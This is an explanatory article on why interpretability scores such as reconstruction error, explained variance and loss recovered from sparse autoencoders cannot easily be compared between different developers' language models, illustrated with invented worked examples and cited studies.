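# Comparing interpretability metrics across AI developers: reconstruction, sparsity and circuit scores, and shared benchmark suites

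## What interpretability metrics measure and what a comparison between developers claims

Interpretability researchers study how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Those in the mechanistic branch study the numbers a network computes between input and output, and the components that compute them. They have built tools that turn these numbers into something a person can read. The tools are imperfect, so their makers also publish scores for how closely the readable version matches the original numbers, how few parts it uses, and how much of a behaviour it reproduces. Many of these scores run from 0 to 1, so it is easy to compare the figures for two companies' models and take the higher-scoring model to be the better understood one.

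Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle shortcuts, which is a serious reason to want to compare interpretability across developers. They argue that inspecting a model's internals could itself be a form of evaluation, provided the resulting claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A ranking of developers by interpretability scores is such a claim, and nobody can test it without knowing what goes into the scores.

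### Activations and single neurons

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector per token, called the activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, these vectors form the residual stream. Each layer adds two updates to the current vector. One comes from an attention module, which carries information between tokens, and the other from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. The activation at layer 12 is the token's initial embedding plus everything the layers up to that point have added. The subject model is the network being studied, as distinct from any tool used to explain it.

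Reading an activation one neuron (one coordinate) at a time mostly fails. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes polysemantic neurons, which respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model encodes more features than its activations have dimensions, so features lie along overlapping directions and share coordinates. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis because polysemantic neurons can also arise in a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

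### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form. For an activation $x$,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D z + b_D .$$

The first equation is the encoder. It produces one number per latent, and the ReLU function sets every negative number to zero, so a latent is either active by some amount or off. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's direction (a column of $W_D$) by that amount and adds up the results, with a constant offset $b_D$. Training minimises

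$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The left-hand term penalises inaccuracy, the right-hand term penalises the total amount of latent activity, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Total activity is a proxy for the number of active latents, which changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient for training. Some later designs fix the number directly. For example, a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latent values for each token and sets the rest to zero.

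A small example may help. It is invented, and far smaller than anything in use. Suppose the activation for the token "Paris" has four numbers, $x = (2.0,\ 1.9,\ 2.3,\ 0.1)$, and the SAE has six latents and no offset. Three of its directions are

- French text: $(1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$
- name of a city: $(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$
- legal citation: $(0,\ 0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6)$

The encoder gives "French text" the value 2, "name of a city" the value 3, and the other four latents zero. The decoder adds $2 \times (1, 0, 0, 0)$ to $3 \times (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and gets $\hat{x} = (2.0,\ 1.8,\ 2.4,\ 0)$. The error is $(0,\ 0.1,\ -0.1,\ 0.1)$, with a squared length of 0.03, compared with 12.91 for the activation. Two labeled latents now approximate four numbers that were hard to interpret. The second neuron is hard to interpret alone because it is high for both city names and legal citations, whose directions both have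 a component along it.

A dictionary's width is the number of latents it contains, here six. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Two are active on "Paris", and if four were active on the next token, L0 over the two tokens would be three. Both figures are much larger in real dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and with L0 from 20 to 1,000, though most earlier work kept L0 between 20 and 200.

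The squared error, suitably normalised, gives a reconstruction score. Researchers can also replace the original activation in the subject model with the reconstruction and record how much the model's next-token predictions worsen, which gives a loss-based score. Neither score depends on the latents' labels, such as "French text" or "name of a city", which somebody has to guess afterwards from the passages on which each latent is active. The autointerp score tests such guesses by having a language model write a description of a latent and then predict from that description where the latent is active.

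### Circuits and ablation

Researchers use SAEs to describe what an activation contains at one point in the network, and circuits to explain how the network performs a task. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out the task. The standard example is completing a repeated pattern. After the tokens A B C A B, many models predict C. Barez and colleagues describe the circuit behind this in a small two-layer model, where two attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention module) are enough. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position. The later one, an induction head, uses that information to find what followed B last time.

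Researchers test such a claim by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with a reference value and seeing what changes. If they ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and the model still predicts C, the circuit is enough to produce that prediction. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of task performance that remains after this ablation. The reference value may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value the component took on some other input. Each choice is a different experiment and can give the same circuit a different score. The units of a circuit also vary. Barez and colleagues note that one team may draw its circuit between whole attention and MLP modules, another between neurons, and a third between the latents of a dictionary, and they describe the resulting metrics as incompatible.

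### Three claims that one table can carry

Most published scores are meant only to show that one method beats another on the same subject model. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), for example, introduces a new type of SAE and compares it with existing ones on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Each comparison uses one model, with L0 matched to within 2 per cent, and the new SAE has the lower reconstruction error in all eight pairings in the main results. *Aligned Training* (2026) tests a training procedure in the same way on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, at three widths and matched L0. Repeating the test on several models guards against a method that happens to suit only one, but it doesn't rank the models. These comparisons are manageable because both methods are applied to the same activations from the same text, so the peculiarities of the model and the text affect both scores and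 largely cancel out.

It is harder to show that one explanation is more complete than another when they explain different models, because fewer factors are held constant. A reconstruction error of 5 per cent is a fraction of a different total in each model, and the missing 5 per cent may not matter equally to both. Some metrics also depend on what the subject model can do. Karvonen and colleagues compared results on Pythia-160M with results on the much larger Gemma-2-2B. The trends in reconstruction agreed, but the metrics that rely on human-labelled concepts behaved quite differently. An SAE design with a clear advantage on one of those metrics in the larger model had no such advantage in the smaller. Their explanation is that the smaller model probably represents concepts such as professions and spelling more weakly. If so, a low score on Pythia-160M is partly due to the model itself, and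 a better SAE would not fully correct it.

The most ambitious claim is that model A is *easier to interpret* than model B. Because this claim is about the models alone, it has to hold whichever tool is used. It also requires comparable effort on both models, which the other two claims do not. Both conditions are hard to meet with the open collections of SAEs. Barez and colleagues record that Gemma Scope, which covers Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU SAEs (each latent has a learned threshold), while Llama Scope, which covers Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, uses TopK. A difference in score between the two collections could come from the models, the SAE design, the length of training, or the data each team used.

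Effort matters because a developer can raise its score by spending more. Karvonen and colleagues found that loss-based scores generally rose with SAE width, and that many metrics kept improving slowly between 50 million and 500 million training tokens. Suppose A's developer spends ten times as much on its SAEs as B's developer and gets a better reconstruction as a result. This supports the claim that A's explanation is more complete, but it isn't evidence that A is the easier model to interpret, since B might have done just as well on the same budget. The phrase "better explained" literally describes the state of the explanation, but a customer or regulator may well take it as a property of the product.

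### The argument in six premises

Suppose that developer A reports 0.95 for its model, developer B reports 0.90, and a reader concludes that A's model is better explained. The conclusion follows only if all of these hold:

1. Both developers computed the same quantity.
2. The baseline that normalises the score means the same in both models.
3. Both measured at an equivalent sparsity and width.
4. Both measured on equivalent data.
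5. The gap of 0.05 exceeds the noise.
6. The score tracks understanding.

A metric's name is a poor guide to whether two developers are reporting the same quantity. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a "relative reconstruction error" that divides the length of the error by the length of the activation, without squaring either. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports the fraction of variance unexplained, which divides the squared error by the variance of the activations around their mean. Squaring alone makes a large difference. On the invented "Paris" token, the unsquared ratio is 0.048 and the squared one is 0.002. A developer who wants higher scores to mean better reconstruction might subtract the ratio from one, and the same reconstruction would then score 0.95 or 0.998.

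Many scores are measured relative to a baseline that depends on the subject model. For example, one loss-based score compares the increase in next-token loss when a layer's activation is replaced by its reconstruction with the increase when the activation is deleted. Suppose the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.1 in both models, while deletion raises it by 2.0 in A and by 1.0 in B. The scores are then $1 - 0.1/2.0 = 0.95$ and $1 - 0.1/1.0 = 0.90$. They differ only because deleting the activation raises the loss more in A than in B.

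An SAE that may use more latents per token normally reconstructs better, so a developer who measures at an L0 of 200 has an advantage over one who measures at 40. Greater width can also improve reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues describe the limiting case, an SAE with infinite width and an L0 of 1, which could hold a separate latent for every activation that ever occurs and reconstruct them all perfectly, but would be about as informative as a list of the activations. Careful studies therefore fix both numbers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* uses a width of 6,144 for nearly all its SAEs and, where the design allows a fixed count, an L0 of 64. Comparisons between models need equivalent settings, which may not be identical, because 64 latents out of 6,144 may be a tighter limit for one model than for another of a different size.

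**Data.** Each of these metrics is an average over some body of text, and a dictionary that works well on one kind of text may work badly on another. Lee and colleagues describe a case where researchers trained SAEs on the same subject model and found a feature for refusing requests in activations from chat-formatted data. The feature did not carry over when the model processed ordinary web text. If one developer scored its SAE on chats and another on web pages, the difference in their scores would reflect both the quality of the dictionaries and the choice of text.

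SAE training starts from random numbers, and the choice of seed matters. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features recur when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data with another seed, and few published comparisons of SAE designs account rigorously for this. Different dictionaries can still earn similar scores. But if B's developer retrained five times and got scores from 0.88 to 0.96, another run could erase A's lead over the reported 0.90.

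**Understanding.** Even if everything so far holds, the score must still relate to what people want from an explanation, and the evidence suggests that reconstruction scores can miss differences that matter. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares three SAEs with 65,536 latents each on one layer of the model Qwen3-8B. The shares of variance they explain differ by at most 0.4 per cent, and their scores on a loss-based metric all fall between 0.991 and 0.993. Yet one of the new variants beats the standard SAE by 8 to 11 per cent at detecting a known concept from a single latent, across a range of sparsity settings. This result does not settle which SAE is the most readable, because all three score within 2.1 points of one another on a test in which a language model describes latents and then predicts from its descriptions.

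*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites experiments on language models with randomised weights, which have learned nothing. In several settings, SAEs on those models earned aggregate scores similar to those of SAEs on trained models. A metric that cannot distinguish a trained model from a random one does not measure understanding of what the model learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four things a good result might mean, any of which can be true without the others: that the SAE recovered the true underlying structure, that descriptions of its latents make correct predictions, that it identifies computations the model really uses, and that it helps with some practical task. To support claims about SAE features, they call for held-out tests, hard counterexamples and controlled interventions,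 and they include reconstruction error only as something to control for. The underlying reason, according to Barez and colleagues, is that an SAE can reproduce an activation in a different way from how the model computed it.

Different uses of a table depend on different premises. When a table compares two methods on one model, the baseline and data are shared almost automatically, so the main concerns are sparsity, noise and whether the metric means anything. Comparing explanations of two different models requires all six premises. Claiming that A is easier to interpret requires all six and equal effort on both models.

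### Whether the numbers belong in one table

Someone could accept that every premise can fail and still think the comparison worth making, because it only has to be good enough for its purpose, which is usually to see whether anyone is making progress. Large gaps show up even when measurement is careless. If one developer's reconstructions severely degrade the model's predictions and another's leave them nearly intact, a change in normalisation is unlikely to reverse the order. A distortion that stays constant from one release to the next also cancels out of the trend. The agreement in reconstruction trends between Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B gives this view some support, although two models are limited evidence. If developers stopped publishing imperfect numbers, outsiders would have only their written assurances, which are harder to check.

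The opposing view is that scores from different models should not appear in the same table at all. A table leaves out the conditions of measurement and presents a ranking, and the resulting distortions don't average out. A developer can raise its fidelity score by letting more latents be active, and the developers that care most about the ranking have the most reason to do so. Specialists are already cautious about ranking SAE methods, which is easier than ranking companies' models by these scores. Barez and colleagues advise readers to treat findings about which SAE design is best as references rather than established rules, because the studies differ in baselines, model families and sparsity. Lamsiyah and colleagues decline to draw up universal rankings of SAE methods for much the same reason.

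The case for rough comparison is strongest when one developer applies a fixed recipe to one family of models, since the baseline and the data then probably change little between releases. It is weak for a gap of 0.05 between two companies' scores. In the loss example above, the two reconstructions did equal damage, and the gap arose only because deletion raised one model's loss twice as much as the other's. How often real models differ by that much, and in which direction, is an empirical question.

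## Reconstruction error and its normalisation

Normalised reconstruction scores, like the loss-based score in the earlier example, have a denominator that comes from the subject model rather than the SAE. Two developers can therefore get very different scores from SAEs that fail in the same way.

### Four measures of one error

The simplest measure is mean squared error (MSE), the squared length of the error averaged over tokens. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides this by the error from always predicting the mean activation $\mu$:

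$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x-\mu\|_2^2}.$$

Perfect reconstruction gives an FVU of 0. An SAE that does only as well as the constant $\mu$ gets 1, and a worse one gets more than 1. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) uses this definition. Explained variance is usually one minus FVU. Cosine similarity, the average over tokens of $x\cdot\hat{x}/(\|x\|\|\hat{x}\|)$, compares only directions. If every reconstruction points in the right direction but is half as long as the original, cosine similarity is 1, while FVU is 0.25 if the mean activation is zero.

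MSE is nearly useless for comparing models because it grows with the square of the activations' scale, which has little to do with what a model computes. A transformer normalises the residual stream before each module, so a model with activations ten times larger could make the same predictions but have an MSE a hundred times higher. MSE also grows with the number of dimensions if the code sums over them instead of averaging.

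Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, computed all these measures for public SAEs on four models. In Gemma-2-2B the MSE rises from 0.14 at layer 0 to 29.9 at layer 25, more than two hundredfold, while explained variance only falls from 0.945 to 0.863. Their averages over layers differ just as much between models:

| Subject model | MSE | Explained variance | Cosine similarity |
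|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.012 | 0.948 | 0.957 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.26 | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.74 | 0.888 | 0.938 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.015 | 0.984 | 0.849 |

Mistral-7B's MSE is 350 times lower than Gemma-2-2B's, but that does not mean the model is 350 times better explained. Explained variance and cosine similarity are harder to dismiss, but they conflict for Mistral-7B, which has the best explained variance of the four models and the worst cosine similarity. Gupte and colleagues advise caution about the size of Mistral-7B's values relative to the others because its row averages only three layers, but that does not explain why the two measures conflict.

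### One dimension with a large variance

FVU removes scale, because multiplying every activation by ten multiplies both numerator and denominator by a hundred. It does not correct for how the variance is spread over the dimensions. Take two invented models. B's activations have 100 dimensions with variance 1 each, and its SAE leaves a total squared error of 20. A has the same 100 dimensions and the same error on them, plus one further dimension with variance 900, which its SAE reconstructs perfectly. Then

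$$\mathrm{FVU}_B = \frac{20}{100} = 0.20, \qquad \mathrm{FVU}_A = \frac{20}{100+900} = 0.02.$$

A's developer reports 98 per cent of variance explained and B's reports 80 per cent, although their SAEs fail equally on the ordinary dimensions. An SAE for A that reconstructed only the large dimension and returned the mean for the hundred ordinary ones would have an error of 100 and an FVU of 0.10, which is still better than B's 0.20.

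The general formula shows why. If $u_j$ is the FVU of dimension $j$ alone and $\sigma_j^2$ its variance, then

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \sum_j w_j u_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

FVU is an average that weights each dimension by its share of the variance. In model A, the large dimension has a weight of 0.9, and the other hundred have a combined weight of 0.1.

### Massive activations

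Real language models have dimensions like this. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found individual values in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than typical ones. They call these massive activations, using "activation" for one coordinate rather than the whole vector. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in their example are massive activations, and all of these occur in two fixed dimensions, on the starting token and the first full stop or line break.

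Massive activations hardly depend on the text. The model's predictions collapsed when Sun and colleagues set these activations to zero, but perplexity (a measure of next-token error) stayed at 5.47 on one test corpus when they used the average over 100 sequences instead. An SAE that reproduces a massive activation is therefore close to reproducing a constant. That constant still contributes a lot of variance because it occurs at only a few tokens.

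As a rough calculation, suppose a value of 2,600 occurs once in every 1,000 tokens and the same dimension is near zero elsewhere. That dimension's variance is about $2{,}600^2/1{,}000$, or 6,760. The ordinary values that Sun and colleagues sampled have standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6, so even at the upper end all 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA2-7B would together contribute only about 1,500. Shortening the test passages from 1,000 tokens to 500 would make the starting token appear twice as often and double the outlier's variance, so an SAE that reconstructs the outlier well would get a better FVU without any change to the SAE.

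Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the effect directly in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* and found up to 99.9 per cent of activation variance along the first principal component, the single direction in which the activations vary most. One dictionary explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Both figures are possible because a third of the remaining 0.1 per cent is only about 0.03 per cent of the total. The large direction also takes up latents. It has no unique sparse decomposition, so each training run reconstructs it from a different set of latents, and on average 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run.

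This may explain the Mistral-7B row. Cosine similarity gives every token equal weight, while explained variance gives most weight to tokens far from the mean. If a handful of extreme tokens account for most of Mistral's variance and the SAE reconstructs those well, explained variance can be excellent even though the SAE reconstructs the typical token poorly. Sun and colleagues do list Mistral-7B among the models with massive activations, but Gupte and colleagues did not test this explanation.

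### Layers, hook points and normalisation

Matching layer numbers doesn't make reconstruction errors comparable between models. Massive activations first appear at layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and at layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B, so an SAE at layer 3 has to reconstruct them in the smaller model but not in the larger. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that the increase happens mainly at one layer, where the MLP and the normalisation step before it make the first token's values hundreds or thousands of times larger than other tokens'.

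A developer also has to choose a hook point, the place within a layer from which to read the activation. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention heads' outputs, the MLP output after normalisation, and the residual stream. FVU was roughly comparable across the three, but errors in the residual stream raised the model's next-token loss more. They conjecture that this is because a single module's output is only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in it changes little downstream.

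Normalisation also raises the question of whether an activation's length should count at all. RMSNorm, the normalisation step in many current models, divides each activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, so the next module receives the direction but not the length. *Size Doesn't Matter* sorted tokens by the length of their activations after subtracting the mean. In the longest quarter, the standard SAE's explained variance was strongly negative, meaning that predicting that quarter's own mean would have been better. The new variants stayed positive there, although all the SAEs had similar aggregate scores. This is possible because variance within the longest quarter is small compared with variance over all tokens, so the same error is large relative to the former and modest relative to the latter. Most of the standard SAE's latents had no counterpart in the new variants, and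 these latents responded to length more than to content, with 86 per cent of their activity falling in the longest quarter.

### Choices in the code

Two teams could agree on the model, layer and hook point and still get different numbers from the same SAE, partly because they treat the mean differently. Some code divides the error by the average squared length $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$, which equals the variance plus $\|\mu\|^2$, instead of by the variance alone. Suppose model B's mean activation has a squared length of 300. Its FVU is still 20/100, or 0.20, but the uncentred ratio is 20/400, or 0.05. B's developer could then report a score of 0.95 instead of 0.80 (one minus the ratio) for the same reconstruction.

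The numerator can vary as well. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines explained variance as

$$1-\frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j-\hat{x}_j)}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j)},$$

and Gupte and colleagues also use the variance of the error. If a reconstruction is wrong by the same vector on every token, the variance of the error is zero and this formula gives a perfect score, while FVU as defined earlier counts the full mistake.

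The averaging method matters more when there are outliers. For example, if 99 ordinary tokens each have a squared error of 20 and a squared distance from the mean of 100, and one extreme token has a squared error of 100 and a squared distance of 10,000, dividing the summed errors by the summed distances gives 2,080/19,900, or about 0.10. Computing the ratio for each token and then averaging gives about 0.20. Code that computes FVU for each batch and averages the results can give a value anywhere between the two, depending on how many batches contain an extreme token.

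Special tokens, such as the one that many models expect at the beginning of a text, can also affect the score. Lieberum and colleagues exclude beginning, end and padding tokens from both training and evaluation, but the effect of this rule depends on the model. *House of Cards* (2024) shows that Mistral-7B has massive activations at the first full stop when the text has no beginning token. If the token is added, the massive activations move from the full stop to the token. Masking the beginning token therefore removes the outlier from the score only if the developer has added that token. In LLaMA2-7B, masking the starting position would still leave the outlier at the first full stop or line break.

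Reconstruction error depends on a token's position, even when special tokens are excluded. Lieberum and colleagues found that in Gemma-2-9B the error starts close to zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens. A test set of short passages will therefore tend to give a lower error than one of long documents.

### The same metric on different inputs

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) encountered the problem within a single subject model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*. In their design, RouteSAE, a small router picks one of several middle layers for each input and passes that layer's activation to a shared SAE. The ordinary SAEs in their comparison read one fixed layer. The normalised errors were about 0.15 for a TopK SAE, 0.18 for RouteSAE, 0.25 for two other single-layer designs and for RouteSAE with random routing, and 0.35 for a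 crosscoder, which reconstructs several layers at once.

Shi and colleagues warn that normalised error "cannot be directly compared between models with distinct input distributions". They argue that activations from several layers are more varied than those from one, and so harder to reconstruct. The warning favours their own method, RouteSAE, which came second, but other results support it. A language model rated descriptions of RouteSAE's latents above 4.4 on a five-point scale, while the TopK SAE's ratings fell from just over 4.0 to about 3.7 as more latents were active. Shi and colleagues call these ratings indicative rather than definitive, since they cover only 100 latents per SAE.

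The router adds a further complication because it determines what the SAE has to reconstruct. A router that mostly selected easy layers would lower the error without improving the dictionary. Shi and colleagues checked for this and found that the router's selections were spread across shallow and deep layers. If normalised error is a doubtful way to compare two sets of layers in one model, there is little reason to trust it for comparing models from different companies.

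### An SAE on a model it was not trained on

Pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero to make it cheaper to run, gives a more controlled comparison. Gupte and colleagues removed half the weights of Gemma-2-2B in three ways. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda also considers how large the inputs to each weight are, and SparseGPT tries to preserve each layer's output. The results at layer 12 were as follows, with loss recovered as the score based on the model's own next-token loss:

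| Version of Gemma-2-2B | MSE | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (unpruned) | 1.54 | 0.875 | 0.989 |
| Magnitude | 2.08 | 0.777 | 0.970 |
| Wanda | 1.57 | 0.852 | 0.986 |
| SparseGPT | 1.83 | 0.816 | 0.990 |

The table shows how well an SAE trained on the dense model transfers to pruned versions of it. Every score comes from the same SAE, which Gupte and colleagues took from its makers and did not retrain, so the results don't establish that pruning makes a model harder to interpret. An SAE trained afresh on the pruned activations might do as well as the original did on the dense model, but they leave that experiment to future work. The distinction matters for developers who train SAEs on one version of a model and deploy a compressed one.

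The Wanda row also shows how the denominator affects the score. MSE is only 2 per cent higher than in the dense model, but the unexplained share of variance rises by 19 per cent, from 0.125 to 0.148. If both figures average over the same tokens, the total variance must have shrunk by about 14 per cent. Most of the apparent loss of quality would then come from the model's activations varying less. In Mistral-7B, explained variance rose after pruning, from 0.984 to 0.986 with Wanda and 0.987 with SparseGPT, although the SAE had never been trained on either pruned version.

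Reconstruction scores can also understate damage. Magnitude pruning cut explained variance at layer 12 by 11 per cent, but cut another score by 65 per cent. That score tests whether switching off chosen latents removes a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession, from a classifier.

### Possible repairs

Whitening is the most obvious remedy. It rotates the activations onto their principal components and rescales each component to variance 1, so that no direction dominates. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) trains SAEs on whitened activations, but converts the reconstruction back to the original coordinates before computing the error, so whitening changes what the SAE learns but not the metric. To fix the metric, a developer would have to compute the error in the whitened coordinates. In the invented example, this correctly gives 0.20 for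 B and 20/101, or 0.198, for A.

The drawback of whitening is that low-variance directions count as much as high-variance ones. If B had another 100 dimensions with a variance of 0.001 each, and its SAE ignored them, ordinary FVU would rise only from 0.200 to 0.201, but whitened FVU would rise to 0.60. Whitening gives these directions the same weight whether they are noise or carry something the model uses.

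Averaging the FVUs of the separate dimensions is simpler. It also gives 0.198 for A, and it suits massive activations, which sit in a few fixed dimensions. But unlike ordinary FVU, the average changes when the axes are rotated. For example, a model might have two dimensions, one with variance 900 that the SAE reconstructs perfectly and one with variance 1 that it misses entirely. The average is 0.5. After a 45-degree rotation, each new dimension has a variance of 450.5 and an error of 0.5, so the average drops to about 0.001 for the same reconstruction.

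Delisle and Tan remove only the first principal component from the activations, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. At the same sparsity, this reduced the damage to the model's predictions by up to 44 per cent and the error on the remaining content by up to 33.9 per cent. If error were measured only outside that component, A and B would both score 0.20. But the method needs a rule for how many components to remove, because scores from developers who remove different numbers are not comparable.

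A baseline helps readers interpret the ordinary metric without replacing it. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs with other methods in safety-critical work, and reporting unused and duplicated latents beside the reconstruction loss. One baseline that takes little compute is principal component analysis (PCA) with as many components as the SAE has active latents per token. Suppose the SAEs in the invented models have 20 active latents per token. PCA then explains 20 per cent of B's variance and leaves an error of 80. In A it captures the large dimension and 19 others, explains 91.9 per cent of the variance, and leaves an error of 81. The SAE's 98 per cent is much less impressive beside that 91.9 per cent. The SAE's error is about a quarter of PCA's in both models (20/80 for B and 20/81 for A).

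PCA can match an SAE's L0 but not its width, since it has at most one component per dimension. A dictionary of random directions can match both, with its encoder trained in the usual way. Width alone considerably increases the variance explained. If activations vary equally in 100 dimensions, a single fixed direction explains 1 per cent of the variance, while the best match for each token among 1,000 random directions explains about 10 per cent. Reporting scores for the SAE, PCA and the random dictionary would let readers separate what the SAE learned from what its size and the shape of the activations would have given anyway.

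## Fidelity measured by the model's own loss

FVU weights each direction of an activation by its variance, which can differ greatly from how much the subject model's later layers use that direction. Loss-based scores account for this use by measuring the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

### Splicing in a reconstruction

*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes the usual procedure as three forward passes (runs of the model from input to prediction) over the same text:

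1. The model runs normally.
2. The model runs again, but at the chosen layer the code passes each token's activation $x$ through the SAE and gives the next layer $\hat{x}$ instead.
3. The model runs a third time with zeros in place of $x$.

Each pass gives a cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. A rise of 0.1 nats means that this probability has typically fallen by about 10 per cent. If the three losses are $L_{\text{orig}}$, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ and $L_{\text{zero}}$, then

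$$\Delta L = L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{orig}}, \qquad \text{loss recovered} = 1-\frac{\Delta L}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{orig}}}.$$

$\Delta L$ is the delta loss. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that loss recovered is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always outputs zeros. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a "cross-entropy loss score" equal to 1 minus loss recovered. An SAE with a loss recovered of 0.98 therefore has a cross-entropy loss score of 0.02, and anyone who assumed that higher was better would rank the SAEs backwards.

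Delta loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole prediction before and after the splice. If $p_t(v)$ and $q_t(v)$ are the probabilities that the original and spliced models give to vocabulary entry $v$ at position $t$, then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_t \sum_v p_t(v)\,\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}.$$

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens and a text has two positions. The original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 at the first position and 0.2 at the second, while the spliced model gives it 0.2 and then 0.8. The average loss is the same, so delta loss is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.83 nats at each position because splicing reversed the model's predictions.

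Delta loss can be negative, since an SAE's error may happen to improve the model's predictions of the text. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that inserting an SAE reduced the loss at some layers of diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. *C²R* (2026) allows for this by interpreting a loss recovered of 1 or more as predictions at least as good as the original model's, and it also reports a KL-based score. KL is never negative and is zero only when the predictions don't change, so it is the better measure of whether an SAE preserves the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

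### Errors that FVU misses

Suppose an activation has a total variance of 1,000, and one direction with a variance of 1 carries the information that the text is in French. An SAE that drops this direction raises FVU by only 0.001, but the model may start predicting English words. Conversely, a large error in a direction that no later layer uses raises FVU without changing the loss.

Delisle and Tan trained an SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B that explains 99.96 per cent of the variance but has a delta loss of 0.115 nats. Their SAE for Gemma-2-9B has a lower delta loss, 0.080 nats, although it explains only about 94 per cent of the variance, based on their figures for the first principal component and the remainder. When they handled the first principal component separately, Qwen's delta loss dropped to 0.065 nats, while its explained variance can have changed by only about 0.01 of a percentage point.

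Squared error is a fair guide to delta loss within one family of SAEs but a poor one between families. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports a clean power-law relationship between the two when only the width of the SAEs varied. But TopK SAEs raised the model's loss less than other designs with the same squared error, and the relationship could break down when the number of active latents was changed after training.

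Lieberum and colleagues made delta loss the primary fidelity metric for Gemma Scope and FVU the secondary one because FVU doesn't measure the downstream effects of an error. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks the two the same way. Other recent work, including *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), still reports loss recovered against zero ablation.

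### Deletion as a baseline

In the earlier example, a delta loss of 0.1 gave model A a score of 95 per cent because deletion raised its loss by 2 nats. If deletion raised the loss by 10 nats, the same delta loss would give a score of 99 per cent. How much deletion raises the loss depends partly on where the SAE is placed in the model.

Deleting the residual stream is an extreme case. Lieberum and colleagues describe the stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to later ones, so setting it to zero removes everything the model has computed about the text. In a model without bias terms (constants that a layer adds whatever its input), every later module then adds only zeros, and the model gives each token in its vocabulary the same probability. The loss is the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 10.8 nats for 50,000 tokens and 12.4 for 250,000. The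 baseline in such a model is therefore the same at every layer and depends only on vocabulary size.

This baseline is also very easy to beat. If the model with a 250,000-token vocabulary has a normal loss of 2.5 nats, the gap between the baseline loss and the normal loss is 9.9 nats. An SAE's score then drops below 0.95 only if it raises the loss by more than about half a nat, which typically means that the probability of the correct token has fallen by about 40 per cent.

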